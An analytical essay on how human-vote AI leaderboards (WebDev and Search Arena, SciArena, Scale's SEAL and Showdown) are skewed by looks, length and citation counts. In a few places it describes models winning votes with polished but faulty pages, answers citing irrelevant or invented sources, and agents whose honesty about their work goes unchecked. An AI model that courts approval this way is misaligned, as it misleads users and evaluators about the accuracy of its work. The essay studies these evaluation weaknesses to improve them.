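Suppose two models each build a booking page for a guest house. One page is attractive, with large photographs and a smooth calendar, but it loses any booking that starts on 29 February. The other is plain and always correct. A user who spends two minutes on them books a few nights next month on each page, and might also check that leaving the name blank produces an error. Both pages pass these tests, so the only difference the user has found is that one looks better.

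If a fault affects a share p of possible bookings and the user tries n of them at random, the chance of hitting it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table applies this to three possible faults in the handsome page. It assumes that everyone who hits the fault votes for the plain page, and that 70% of the others prefer the handsome one (s = 0.7 in the toy model).

| Fault in the handsome page | Share of bookings affected | Chance of hitting it in one booking | In five bookings | Handsome page's votes after five bookings |
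|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "Book" button does nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Three-night stays that run past the end of a month fail | about 10% | 10% | 41% | 41% |
| Arrivals on 29 February fail | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.3% | 70% |

With the month-end fault, the better-looking page would still win 63% of the votes if users made one booking, but it would lose if they made five. For the leap-day fault, a user would have to try almost 500 dates before d reached the 29% needed to cancel the advantage of the page's looks. Real users would catch the faults less often than the formula suggests, because they tend to pick dates in the next few weeks.

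Votes after a trial penalize faults roughly in proportion to how often they occur, which is reasonable in one respect, because a fault that few testers hit will also affect few customers. But the votes do not reflect how much damage a fault does. A short trial would probably miss both a page that loses one booking every few years, which is a nuisance, and one that occasionally shows a guest someone else's card details, which is dangerous.

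### Faults that a longer trial would not reveal

Ordinary users won't find some faults however long they click around a site. A login form can work and still store passwords in readable text, which a user would discover only by inspecting the code or attacking the site. A sighted voter with a mouse may notice nothing wrong with a page that is unusable for a blind person with a screen reader or for someone who cannot use a mouse. Arena's instructions to models in the original WebDev Arena mention colours and spacing, but not security or accessibility.

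A website can also contain false statements, as a chat answer can, and running it does not make them easier to spot. Invented customer reviews or sales figures may even make a page look more finished. Sample data is harmless when the user asks for it, as in one Arena prompt for a cryptocurrency tracker with made-up holdings, but an application meant to display real prices could show plausible invented ones.

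Programs that do calculations have a similar problem. One of Arena's example prompts asks for a tool that plots a function with its first and second derivatives. A wrong curve can be as smooth as a right one, and a user learning calculus may be unable to tell them apart. Here d depends on the voter's knowledge, as it does for text. The vote also offers no separate check on whether an agent told the truth about its work.

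### How much appearance counts

If the voter finds no fault, the better-looking page has an advantage. There is fairly good evidence that appearance wins votes on websites, but no study has completely separated the effect of appearance from that of function.

*WebViSE* (2026) comes closest to an experiment. The researchers had several models build websites with and without added guidance on visual design. Four evaluators compared the results without knowing which was which, with one evaluator judging each pair. For every model, they preferred the version with guidance more often, by margins of 12 to 34 percentage points, even though the researchers had told them not to favour a site just because it had more animation or visual effects. But the guidance may also have changed how well the sites worked, so the margins can't be attributed to looks alone.

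*ArtifactsBench* (2025) compared an automated score with votes from WebDev Arena. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked slightly higher on the automated score than in the votes. The researchers attribute this to robust, fast and extensible code that human voters may undervalue, but the evidence is limited to a small difference for one model.

Liu, Zou and colleagues at Tencent built a more thorough automated tester for *WebCraftBench* (2026). An agent explores each application for up to 100 steps, while the system tracks which parts of the code have run and directs the agent to the parts it has missed. Models then score the application on looks, usability and whether it meets the user's requirements. The scores agreed with 168 of 197 human votes (85.3%) from an internal copy of Code Arena. The ranking of 17 models had a correlation of 0.89 with Code Arena's.

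Voters and the automated tester generally agreed more often when the two applications' scores were further apart. But the automated score also includes appearance, so this does not prove that voters reward functionality.

BigCodeArena's records include a user whose attention moved from function to looks. The user asked for an event planner, then chose a date and time, entered a video link and created a test event. Once that worked, they called the page "boring" and asked for emojis, graphics and exciting colours. Wanting an attractive page is reasonable, but polish can also win votes for a page with a fault that the voter never found.

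A leaderboard could ask its voters to put function first. *WebCoder* (2026), a study of a model trained to build websites, had annotators with front-end experience judge 160 pairs of applications. They checked each requirement first, then considered looks and overall usability. An application that failed to start automatically lost. This procedure should make undeserved votes less common, but the study did not have the same pairs judged without this order, so the size of the effect is unknown. Voting would also take longer, and voters would need to be paid.

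Arena's original style control would not solve this problem, because it adjusts for the length and formatting of a text answer, which have little to do with how a web page looks.

### Narrow tasks, few users and slower votes

This design works only for answers that a user can run, which excludes medical advice, history, most everyday questions and much of programming. Arena acknowledged that the original WebDev Arena left out other web frameworks and server-side software, and that real projects rarely fit in a single file. Code Arena now handles projects with many files, but the WebDev ranking still covers only the front end. Copilot Arena, which doesn't require users to run code, collected votes on code in 103 programming languages.

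Voters are self-selected, as they are elsewhere on Arena. BigCodeArena advertised in open-source communities and drew its conversations from just over 500 IP addresses. On WebDev Arena, many early users clicked a sample prompt on the main screen instead of writing their own. As a check, Arena removed repeated prompts, which cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473 but barely changed the ranking.

Votes also take longer. The average session on BigCodeArena lasted 32 seconds for React applications and 60 seconds for plain web pages, compared with a median of seven seconds to vote on Copilot Arena. The Carnegie Mellon and Arena researchers who studied Code Arena kept only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. Arena could apply the same one-minute minimum to the leaderboard, which would probably raise d but would also discard votes from users who decide faster.

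Having fewer votes is less of a problem here than on Arena Expert, because the models' scores are further apart. Arena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) had 59,038 votes on 11 December 2025, about a month after Code Arena's launch. The first and seventh models were 124 points apart, and the top seven scores had margins of error of 10 to 17 points either way. On Arena Expert, the first and thirtieth models were 84 points apart. Voters can easily tell working applications from broken ones, which would produce wide gaps like these, but so would a widely shared taste for one model's designs.

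## Search Arena: voting on answers with citations

Search Arena, a separate tab that Arena launched on 18 March 2025, lets voters check a factual answer by opening the pages it cites. Two anonymous models with web access answer the same question, with links in the text and an expandable list of references. Users can ask follow-up questions and vote at any point, with the same four choices as on the text leaderboard.

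*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the first seven weeks of data. The researchers worked at Berkeley, and several had helped to build Arena. Their published dataset contains 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes. The 11,650 users came from 136 countries and wrote in 71 languages, with about 58% of prompts in English. The search models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI.

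Only 19.3% of the prompts were factual lookups, such as who invented lambda calculus. Miroyan and colleagues report on their conference poster that another 18.6% were requests to combine facts from several sources, and that analysis, recommendations and explanations made up 10 to 11% each. One link can often settle a factual lookup, but it helps less with a question such as which laptop to buy, though it can still confirm a price.

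### Matching claims to cited pages

To test whether voters reward citations that actually support an answer, the researchers sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages, using transcripts for YouTube videos. After dropping conversations whose pages they could not retrieve, they had 780 conversations and more than 20,000 pages.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then split each answer into claims and paired each claim with its link. For every pair, the model read the page and labeled it as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts checked some of the labels, but the paper gives no error rate.

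To relate these labels to votes, the researchers counted the supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations in each answer and added the counts to the Bradley–Terry regression, as LMSYS had done with length and formatting. If one answer has six supporting citations and the other has two, the feature is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5 before rescaling. Twelve citations against four also gives 0.5, so the coefficient does not measure the effect of one extra link.

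Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, both measured as changes in the log-odds of winning. With the usual rescaling, one unit is one standard deviation. An answer one unit ahead on supporting citations, and otherwise equal, would win about 57.1% of votes, a lead of about 50 rating points. The same advantage in irrelevant citations would give about 56.8%, or about 47 points.

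The paper shows the uncertainty only in a chart, but it can be roughly estimated. If each of the 780 conversations supplied one vote, each coefficient would have a margin of error of at least 0.14 either way, far larger than the gap of 0.012 between the two. The votes therefore show no preference for supporting citations, but they can't rule out a substantial one. The poster's conclusion that users "are not sensitive to relevance and quality" of sources is stronger than this sample supports.

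Citations that contradicted an answer's claims had no significant effect on votes. If many voters had opened the links and penalized the contradictions, the regression coefficient should have been clearly negative. But contradictions may have been too rare for the regression to detect a penalty.

An irrelevant citation also does not make a claim false. When the researchers read examples, they found invented connections and loosely related sources. They also found inferences that differed only subtly from the cited page, so a voter could open the page and still believe it supported the claim.

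### Whether citations cause the votes

The regression includes a score for each model, which helps keep the overall success of models that cite a lot from being attributed to their citations. But differences between individual answers could still affect the results. An answer that makes twenty claims has room for more citations of every kind than one that makes five. If voters prefer thorough answers, the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations could both be positive even if no voter looked at a link.

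Length does not seem to fully explain the link between citations and votes. In an earlier analysis of about 7,000 votes, Arena put answer length, number of citations and source types into one regression, and length and number of citations both remained significant. But two answers of equal length can differ in how much they cover or how current they are.

Experiments that hold the text constant give better evidence about cause. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers taken from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. Some participants saw reference links and others did not, and they randomly replaced some of the links with broken or invented ones. Links raised trust on average, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was significant for inflation policy, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not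 for the other six topics, which included vaccines and gun control.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, in which 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated its short answers. The researchers attached no links, one link or five, and for some participants they used random links taken from other people's questions. Random citations still raised trust, but less than valid ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

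These experiments measured trust in single answers, whereas Arena's voters choose between two, but they make it likely that some votes go to answers simply because they have links. The comparison of five links with one suggests that part of the advantage of heavily cited answers on Search Arena comes from something else, such as fuller coverage. Arena could test this by showing the links to some voters and hiding them from others.

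### Length, sources and citation format

Across all votes, users favored longer answers (a coefficient of 0.334, or about 58 points per standard deviation) and answers with more citations (0.209, or about 36 points). The length coefficient fell to 0.156 on factual lookups, perhaps because people looking for a single fact don't want a long answer. The number of citations mattered most when users asked for analysis and had no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. Users can often test such advice themselves, so they may rely less on signs of authority.

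The type of source had a smaller effect. With the number of citations held constant, links to technology sites such as Stack Overflow had a coefficient of 0.073, community sites and blogs 0.061, and social media 0.057. Wikipedia's was −0.071, though this doesn't necessarily mean that voters distrust it. In one losing answer the researchers examined, the model cited Wikipedia for sports news, while its rival cited a news outlet with more recent information. Arena's earlier analysis found no significant effect for any type of source once it also controlled for length and number of citations.

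Citation format made almost no difference to votes. Each company displays links in its own way, which could reveal which model wrote an answer, so Arena randomly showed answers in either the company's format or a standard one. In the first 7,000 votes, the standard format had a small advantage (a coefficient of 0.044, or about 8 points), and the rankings barely changed. In the larger dataset, Miroyan and colleagues found no significant effect on votes. Because Arena assigned the formats at random, this is better evidence of causation than the other coefficients, but it concerns only how links look, not how many there are or whether they support the answer's claims.

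### Swapping search and non-search models

The researchers also tested whether search itself helps a model win. They entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web access in the text arena, where it faced only the same model without web access, and hid its citations so that the links could not sway voters. They then entered the version without web access in Search Arena, where it faced the search models.

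| | Text arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | 544 | 315 |
| Search model preferred | 143 (26%) | 126 (40%) |
| Non-search model preferred | 156 (29%) | 90 (29%) |
| Tie | 245 (45%) | 99 (31%) |
| Reported p-value | 0.244 | 0.009 |

In the text arena, the two versions did about equally well overall. The search version won more often on factual lookups (p = 0.012), and the other version did slightly better at tasks such as rewriting a text (p = 0.077). The overall p-values match one-sided tests. Two-sided tests would roughly double them without changing the conclusions.

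The results on factual lookups are the most encouraging for Search Arena's design. Voters preferred answers that drew on the web even though they could not see any citations. The researchers attribute this to more precise dates, names and figures in those answers. Nobody checked which answers were correct, so voters may have recognised better information or may just have liked precise-sounding detail.

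In Search Arena, the model without web access won 42% of the battles that had a winner. It had neither current information nor links to show, so the result does not separate the value of searching from the appeal of citations. Its opponents were also different models, not just versions of itself with search added.

A comparison with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with known answers, suggests that Search Arena votes mostly reflect qualities other than accuracy on simple facts. On a sample of 500 questions, ten of the search models scored between 89% and 93%. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with search got 91.2% right but won only 29.3% of its Search Arena battles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with search got 90.6% right and won 66.7%. Models that can look up simple facts differ little on such questions, so a ranking has to separate them by something else, which could be sounder analysis or more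 persuasive presentation.

### How often people open the links

The published Search Arena data include votes, conversations and the addresses of the pages that models retrieved, but the paper does not mention any record of clicks. When Arena moved Search Arena to its main site, King, Miroyan and Wu wrote in *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference* that references make answers feel credible "even if users don't click the links". Studies of other services suggest that most people don't click them.

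In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in it on about 1% of visits. These were ordinary searches, and someone asked to judge an answer might be more careful.

A small study that did ask people to judge answers found more checking, but still not much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Their satisfaction stayed high, even with systems whose references were less accurate. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations in 9.8% of the answers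 that had any, and just hovering over a citation number to see the address counted as a check.

The interface can affect how often people click on citations. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), an experiment with 372 people who wrote essays with an AI assistant, participants clicked on citations significantly more often when they had to click to see the source's content. They averaged about four clicks, while the assistant showed them roughly 26 citations.

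Some Search Arena voters may have seen answers with no links to open. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, an analysis of about 14,000 Arena conversations, found no clickable citation in 92% of Gemini's answers. This is hard to reconcile with Arena's own analysis, which counted and classified Gemini's citations. If the figure is right, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top of the ranking largely without links, and citations affect the result less than the coefficients suggest.

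In the toy model, links can raise d, because voters can use them to find errors, but they can also raise s, because they make an answer more convincing. If a false answer would win 70% of the voters who miss its error, and it then gains one standard deviation in number of citations, s rises to about 74%, assuming the coefficient of 0.209 is causal. The detection rate needed to cancel the false answer's advantage rises from 29% to 33%. Links would therefore have to make at least four more voters in a hundred notice the error and vote against it to offset their own appeal, and they may not, because these studies suggest that checking is rare.

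### When the voters are researchers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a similar leaderboard for scientific questions, produced a different result. It collected more than 20,000 votes on answers that cite research papers. The initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The site gave both models the same retrieved passages and removed most formatting from their answers.

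| Feature | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | counted with irrelevant ones |

On SciArena, the number of citations hardly affected votes, but answers lost votes when their citations did not support them. This is the best evidence that citations can help voters detect weak answers, if the voters know the field. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the researchers who voted opened the cited papers, and some may have recognised a misused paper from its title alone.

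The comparison has weaknesses. SciArena grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones, so the penalty it found could come largely from the contradictions. It also used a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to label them. Both models in each SciArena vote worked from the same passages, so a long list of references may have been a weaker sign to voters of how well a model had searched.

### Scoring citation support directly

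The simplest way for a leaderboard to stop relying on voters to open links is to treat the number of citations as a matter of style and remove its effect from the scores. When Arena tried this on its first 7,000 votes, more models shared the same rank. But like style control, this adjustment can remove deserved credit, because it doesn't distinguish useful sources from useless ones.

Miroyan and colleagues recommend adding objective measures of factuality and of whether citations match the claims they accompany, and possibly combining these measures with predicted preferences in one score. Their labelling method could already measure the share of an answer's citations that support its claims. Using a share instead of a count would stop models from gaining by adding links. Arena has since added factuality scores to Search Arena, and Surge uses expert raters who open the citations.

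Checking citations costs far more than collecting votes. The researchers stopped at about 800 conversations because downloading pages was difficult and the language model was expensive to run. At their rate of about 26 pages per conversation, checking every battle behind the 335,858 votes that Arena (2026) listed on 26 March would mean reading more than eight million pages. A random sample would be enough to compare models, although it would still miss pages that block automated readers.

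Voting scales well. The top eight models on that date had margins of error of only 5 to 9 points, and the prompts cover a much wider range of everyday questions than expert prompts or websites do. But the votes are fairly noisy. When three experts reviewed 100 Search Arena battles, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement was higher when programmers re-judged BigCodeArena's comparisons.

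Even a perfect check of whether citations support an answer's claims would let some false claims through. If a model repeats a false claim from a blog and links to the blog, the claim passes because the citation supports it.

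## Scale's SEAL and Showdown: vetted experts, then user votes

A rater who already knows the subject can reject a false claim even if the cited page supports it. In May 2024 Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, launched the SEAL leaderboards, which relied on such raters. Scale tested people for expertise, then had them judge answers to prompts it kept secret. In September 2025 it added Showdown, where people who do data work for Scale vote during their own chats with AI models.

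Scale named its first leaderboards SEAL, after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) announced rankings for coding, instruction following, mathematics and languages. Experts wrote new prompts for each subject. Scale interviewed would-be raters and gave them tests, including "golden tasks" whose answers it already knew.

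Scoring differed by subject. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, answers to fifth-grade problems on the mathematics board were marked right or wrong, so preferences did not affect the scores. On the Spanish board, raters compared answers using 16 criteria, including style, correctness and internal contradiction.

### How a coding answer got its score

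Scale Labs' *Coding* describes the coding board in the most detail. Scale recruited people with software or data science experience to write the prompts, and barred them from copying public code or questions, which models might have seen in training. The writers produced about 2,500 prompts with sample answers. Reviewers, using tests that ran the code, cut these to 1,500, and internal auditors then cut them to 1,000. About 21% of the final prompts asked for new code, 15% for a fix and 14% for an explanation.

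To compare two models, Scale gave both the same randomly chosen prompt. Raters first judged each answer separately, marking yes or no for whether it followed the prompt, was correct, ran efficiently and was readable. To judge correctness, they had to check the claims in the text, which Scale warned often takes outside research, and confirm that the code produced the right output. They had to compile and run any substantial code. They then compared the two answers on a seven-point scale and explained in writing both this rating and every "no".

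Three raters did each comparison independently. Two layers of reviewers checked the ratings, and auditors re-examined a random 10% of the tasks.

This routine should raise the detection rate d more than expertise alone would, because a SEAL rater had to decide first whether an answer was right, while an Arena voter can choose the better-looking answer without considering correctness. Suppose a prompt asks for a database query that lists every customer with their number of orders, and one answer is well explained but omits customers who have never ordered. A rater who runs the query on a small table will see the omission if the table includes such a customer.

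However, raters' judgments of correctness did not decide the ranking. Scale AI's *Methodology* explains that the company reduced each comparison to a win, a loss or a tie and fitted Bradley–Terry scores, as Arena does. The published rules did not stop a rater from preferring an answer they had marked incorrect.

Scale also doesn't explain how it merged the three ratings, which matters for subtle errors. If each rater has a 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one of the three will notice it 66% of the time, but a majority will notice it only 22% of the time. With a majority vote, three raters would therefore catch fewer of these errors than one rater would, unless the reviewers acted on a single rater's objection.

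Scale did not publish how often its raters catch errors. It could have measured this by adding answers with known errors to the comparisons, much as it used golden tasks to select raters.

The instruction-following board put less weight on overall preference. Scale Labs' *Instruction Following* lists 1,054 prompts by more than 40 writers with backgrounds in fields such as linguistics, cognitive psychology and education. Raters answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each of two answers before comparing them. The final scores are percentages, from 79% to 92%, so they probably come from the yes-or-no questions. Charm does little to help an answer on questions such as whether it kept to the requested format. But many of the prompts asked for poems, stories or jokes, where accuracy hardly matters.

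### What a few hundred comparisons can resolve

Careful rating is slow, so an expert leaderboard has fewer comparisons and wider margins of error. If two models are evenly matched, the measured win rate after n comparisons has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, a change of one percentage point in the win rate is worth about 6.95 rating points. A 95% margin covers 1.96 standard errors either way, so

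margin ≈ 1.96 × (0.5/√n) × 695 ≈ 681/√n points.

Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many comparisons. The table shows how much rater time this would take for one new model if three raters each spent ten minutes on every comparison, the limit BigCodeArena set for its expert programmers. It excludes reviewers' and auditors' time.

| Comparisons | 95% margin | Rater hours |
|---|---|---|
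| 100 | ±68 points | 50 |
| 600 | ±28 points | 300 |
| 1,000 | ±22 points | 500 |
| 4,600 | ±10 points | 2,300 |
| 50,000 | ±3 points | 25,000 |

The formula fits Scale's early results well. Scale AI's *Leaderboards* listed 13 coding models with margins from about 22 to 35 points. If each model was compared with each of the other 12 on 50 prompts, the batch size DeepLearning.AI reported, its 600 comparisons should give a margin of about 28. The fit also suggests that Scale counted the three ratings of each comparison as one result, because 1,800 separate results would have given a margin of about 16. The whole board would have needed 3,900 comparisons and 11,700 ratings.

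When Scale retired the coding board in March 2025, it listed 28 models. The leader, at 1237 points, was 100 points ahead of the second, a lead much too large to be chance. The next eight models scored from 1137 down to 1083, and their margins of error all overlapped. Scale's stated rule ranks a model by counting only the models that are clearly better, so these eight should have shared second place, but the final table numbers them 2 to 9.

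Wide margins of error may still be worth accepting, because extra votes reduce only random error. In the toy model, a false but polished answer in one battle out of five gave a model an undeserved 18 points. With about 1,400 votes, the margin of error is also 18 points. Beyond that, more votes from the same inattentive voters mainly make the wrong score more precise, and the money would be better spent raising d.

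### Who has seen the private prompts

Scale kept its prompts private to stop developers from training models on the test. But to test a model that ran only on its developer's servers, Scale had to send the prompts there, and the developer could record them. So by default, Scale ranked a model only if its developer had not received the prompts before. It allowed exceptions for major launches, and promised to show those models in grey with a warning.

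Scale made exceptions almost at once. It tested GPT-4o 29 days after testing another OpenAI model, and a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro 29 days after the previous version. Scale considered the risk low because the interval was short and the developers did not know about the tests.

By the end, the coding board included at least seven Google models and six from OpenAI, released over many months. This is hard to reconcile with a first-time rule unless Scale replaced the prompts or routinely made exceptions. Scale had promised to refresh its prompt sets, but its description of the board mentions only one set of 1,000 prompts.

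In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (2026), Truong, Wang and colleagues compare such leaderboards with the SAT, the American college admission test. The SAT's owner keeps current questions secret but publishes what the test is meant to measure, along with studies of how well scores predict college grades. The researchers recommend that AI tests also keep their questions private and make their design public. They warn that AI tests leak more easily than school exams, because a server can store every question while a student remembers only a few, and advise replacing questions regularly.

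Truong and colleagues rate SEAL high on the privacy of its content but only low to moderate on the openness of its design. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests or examine the answers a model got wrong. Scale said in 2024 that it planned to have trusted third parties review its work, and Truong and colleagues still describe that review as planned.

Private prompts also do little to stop pleasing but wrong answers from scoring well. A developer can learn that raters like confident, well-formatted replies without seeing the questions, and can train a model to write that way on any subject. Keeping prompts private makes correct answers harder to memorise, but it doesn't change d or s.

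### When the judge sells training data

Scale earns money from some of the developers whose models it ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) notes that the company listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers. A firm in this position has a reason to choose prompts and criteria that favor its clients, and if the prompts are secret, nobody outside can check whether it did. Smaller developers who aren't clients might be at a disadvantage. The paper suggests that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties and separate the staff who sell data from those who evaluate models, as financial firms separate departments to avoid conflicts of interest.

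They also describe a bias that can arise without bad faith. Suppose a company's annotators write the examples a customer uses to train its model, and the same annotators, or people hired and trained in the same way, later rate the model's answers. The model has learned to write the way they like, so they may prefer its answers even if another model's are more accurate. Using experts doesn't remove this problem, because they also prefer some styles of writing to others.

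Bansal and Maini tried to estimate the effect in a simulation, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for the annotators of two data companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two trained models on 805 new prompts. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, and Claude preferred the model trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time. The GPT-4o-trained model led by 7 rating points when GPT-4o judged, and the Claude-trained model led by 81 when Claude judged, a swing of 88 points.

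The researchers calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. Both figures come from the same disagreement over 93 answers, divided by different totals, though the researchers suggest that the difference may reflect how the two models judge. The experiment can show that the judges disagree in the expected direction, but not how much of the disagreement is due to each judge. It probably also overstates the problem for human raters, because all the answers from one stand-in share one model's habits, whereas thousands of workers have more varied tastes.

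There is no public evidence that Scale adjusted a ranking to please a customer. Its main safeguards, the private prompts and the first-time rule, protect against cheating by developers but not against a biased evaluator, and keeping the prompts secret makes such bias harder to detect. An outside reviewer could test for it by having independent experts re-rate a random sample of comparisons, then checking whether Scale's raters favoured customers' models more than those experts did.

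### From expert raters to written criteria

Scale has largely moved away from having experts compare answers. It retired the instruction-following leaderboard in January 2025 and the coding leaderboard two months later. In March 2026 it introduced Scale Labs, a research group that it says builds on "the work of SEAL".

In October 2026 Scale Labs listed 19 leaderboards, none with the Elo-style scores that the original coding board used. It summed up its approach as "Humans design complex evaluations" while language models "scale" them. Experts still contribute, but mostly before the test begins. According to Scale Labs, licensed clinicians wrote the 718 conversations in DistressBench, which covers suicide and self-harm, and the criteria for grading the replies. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published on 2 December, announced a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve AI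 systems and the results are scored on a hidden test. Two human researchers review each task, but the scoring is automatic.

Scale's overview does not give the grading method for each board, so it is unclear how many still use people to grade answers. Human judgment may still matter where work has no simple answer key, as on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real remote jobs. But none of the 19 boards ranks models by having vetted experts choose between two answers, which was SEAL's distinctive feature in 2024.

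Written criteria leave a grader less freedom to reward a pleasant manner, since each criterion covers something specific. They also increase the company's influence in one respect, because whoever writes the criteria decides what counts as a good answer.

The question became more pressing in June 2025, when Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale for about $14 billion and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. In October 2026 Meta's Muse models led five of the 19 boards and filled the top three places on DistressBench and on the finance and legal tests. Meta's models may simply be good at these tasks, and other companies' models led the remaining boards. But without an outside review, readers can't rule out that the criteria reflect tastes that Meta's models learned from Scale's data.

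### Showdown: a vote in the middle of a chat

Showdown went back to ordinary preference voting. It collects votes in Playground, a chat app that gives free access to leading models to the contributors who do data work on Scale's Outlier platform. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes a Scale product manager as saying that participation is unpaid and that contributors see the free access as a perk.

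Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how users vote. People using Playground for their own tasks are occasionally invited to compare two answers. They can decline only before either answer appears, so they cannot drop out because the answers look hard to judge. If they accept, Playground shows a reply from the model they have been using beside one from another model, with neither model named. They choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The chat then continues from the winning reply.

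Scale fits Bradley–Terry scores to these votes and adjusts for any advantage or disadvantage a model gets from being the one already in use. Arena later found this bias in its own mid-conversation battles.

Users supply votes much faster than paid experts do. By May 2026 Scale Labs had 45,500 votes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5,400 for the newer Claude Opus 4.7. At the rate assumed in the table, experts would have needed almost 23,000 hours to supply the votes for Opus 4.6 alone. The formula gives margins of about 3 points for Opus 4.6 and 9 for Opus 4.7, so their scores of 1070.6 and 1062.2 were too close to separate, and Scale ranked both first.

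Showdown may since have closed. By September 2026, Scale Labs had removed Showdown's results from its home page and the link from the site's menu. Scale does not appear to have announced a closure.

### The people and questions behind the votes

Scale knows much more about its voters than Arena knows about its own. It verifies their identity, limits each to one account and takes their profession and education from their résumés. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) reported that the voters came from more than 100 countries and used 70 languages, and that Scale could rank models separately by country, age, profession and language. At launch, Google's Gemini did better with people writing in other languages than with those writing in English, and users over 50 placed it level with Claude and ChatGPT.

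About 32% of voters lived in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Their median age was 31. Voters who took part in fewer than 20 battles accounted for 95% of all battles, so no small group dominated the results.

They were also unusually well educated, though Scale overstates by how much. The technical report states that 88.6% had a college degree and 56.6% had an advanced or professional one. But the first figure includes current college students, and the second includes anyone with a bachelor's degree and a professional job.

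Showdown's questions were closer to everyday use than Arena's. Coding made up 12.4% of its prompts, whereas programming and AI account for about 30% of Arena's. Most Showdown prompts scored three or less on a five-point difficulty scale, meaning someone with a high school or college education could answer them. A language model assigned these labels.

Showdown therefore represents working adults and ordinary requests better than a site that attracts AI enthusiasts. But people who sign up for data work are not a random sample of the public. Many have judged AI answers against a client's guidelines, which may make them more alert to errors. The bias that Bansal and Maini describe is also more likely, because the voters and the training data come from the same workforce.

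### Length, formatting and waiting time

Showdown's voters strongly favoured long answers. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale adjusts the scores for length and formatting, much as Arena's style control does, and also for how long an answer takes to load. Voters tended to prefer the slower answer, and Scale suggests they may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought.

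| Model | Rank with no adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Formatting only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The adjustments moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, from first place to fourth. OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale adjusted only for formatting.

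Adjusting for loading time is harder to justify than adjusting for formatting. Reasoning before answering makes a model slower but may make its answers more accurate, so the adjustment can remove credit for being right. None of the three features measures confidence, flattery or agreement with the user.

### Harder questions and different professions

Reasoning helped less on Showdown than on Arena's expert prompts. At launch, the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.1 had 1094 points and the thinking version 1067, so the ordinary version would be expected to win about 54% of battles between them. When Scale sorted battles between thinking and ordinary Claude models by difficulty, the thinking versions did better on hard prompts, but such prompts were too rare to change the overall result.

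In November 2025, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* reported a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-5. Users consistently ranked it well below other models, although GPT-5 Chat was among the leaders. If most questions are easy enough for both models to answer correctly, style is a fair way to choose between them. It would be more worrying if voters had missed better reasoning on hard questions, but the votes alone cannot show whether they did.

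Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, tested whether people in different jobs prefer different models, using 108,176 prompts from battles and 12 groups of professions. A regression that included profession fitted the votes significantly better than one with only the style features. The test statistic was 393, where chance alone would give about 209, and it was still 305 after they accounted for prompt topic.

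With so many battles, even a small effect is statistically significant. If the test used all of them, the first figure corresponds to a typical shift of roughly 14 points in the rating gap between two models, and the second to about 10. Neither shift would change the win rate by more than about two percentage points.

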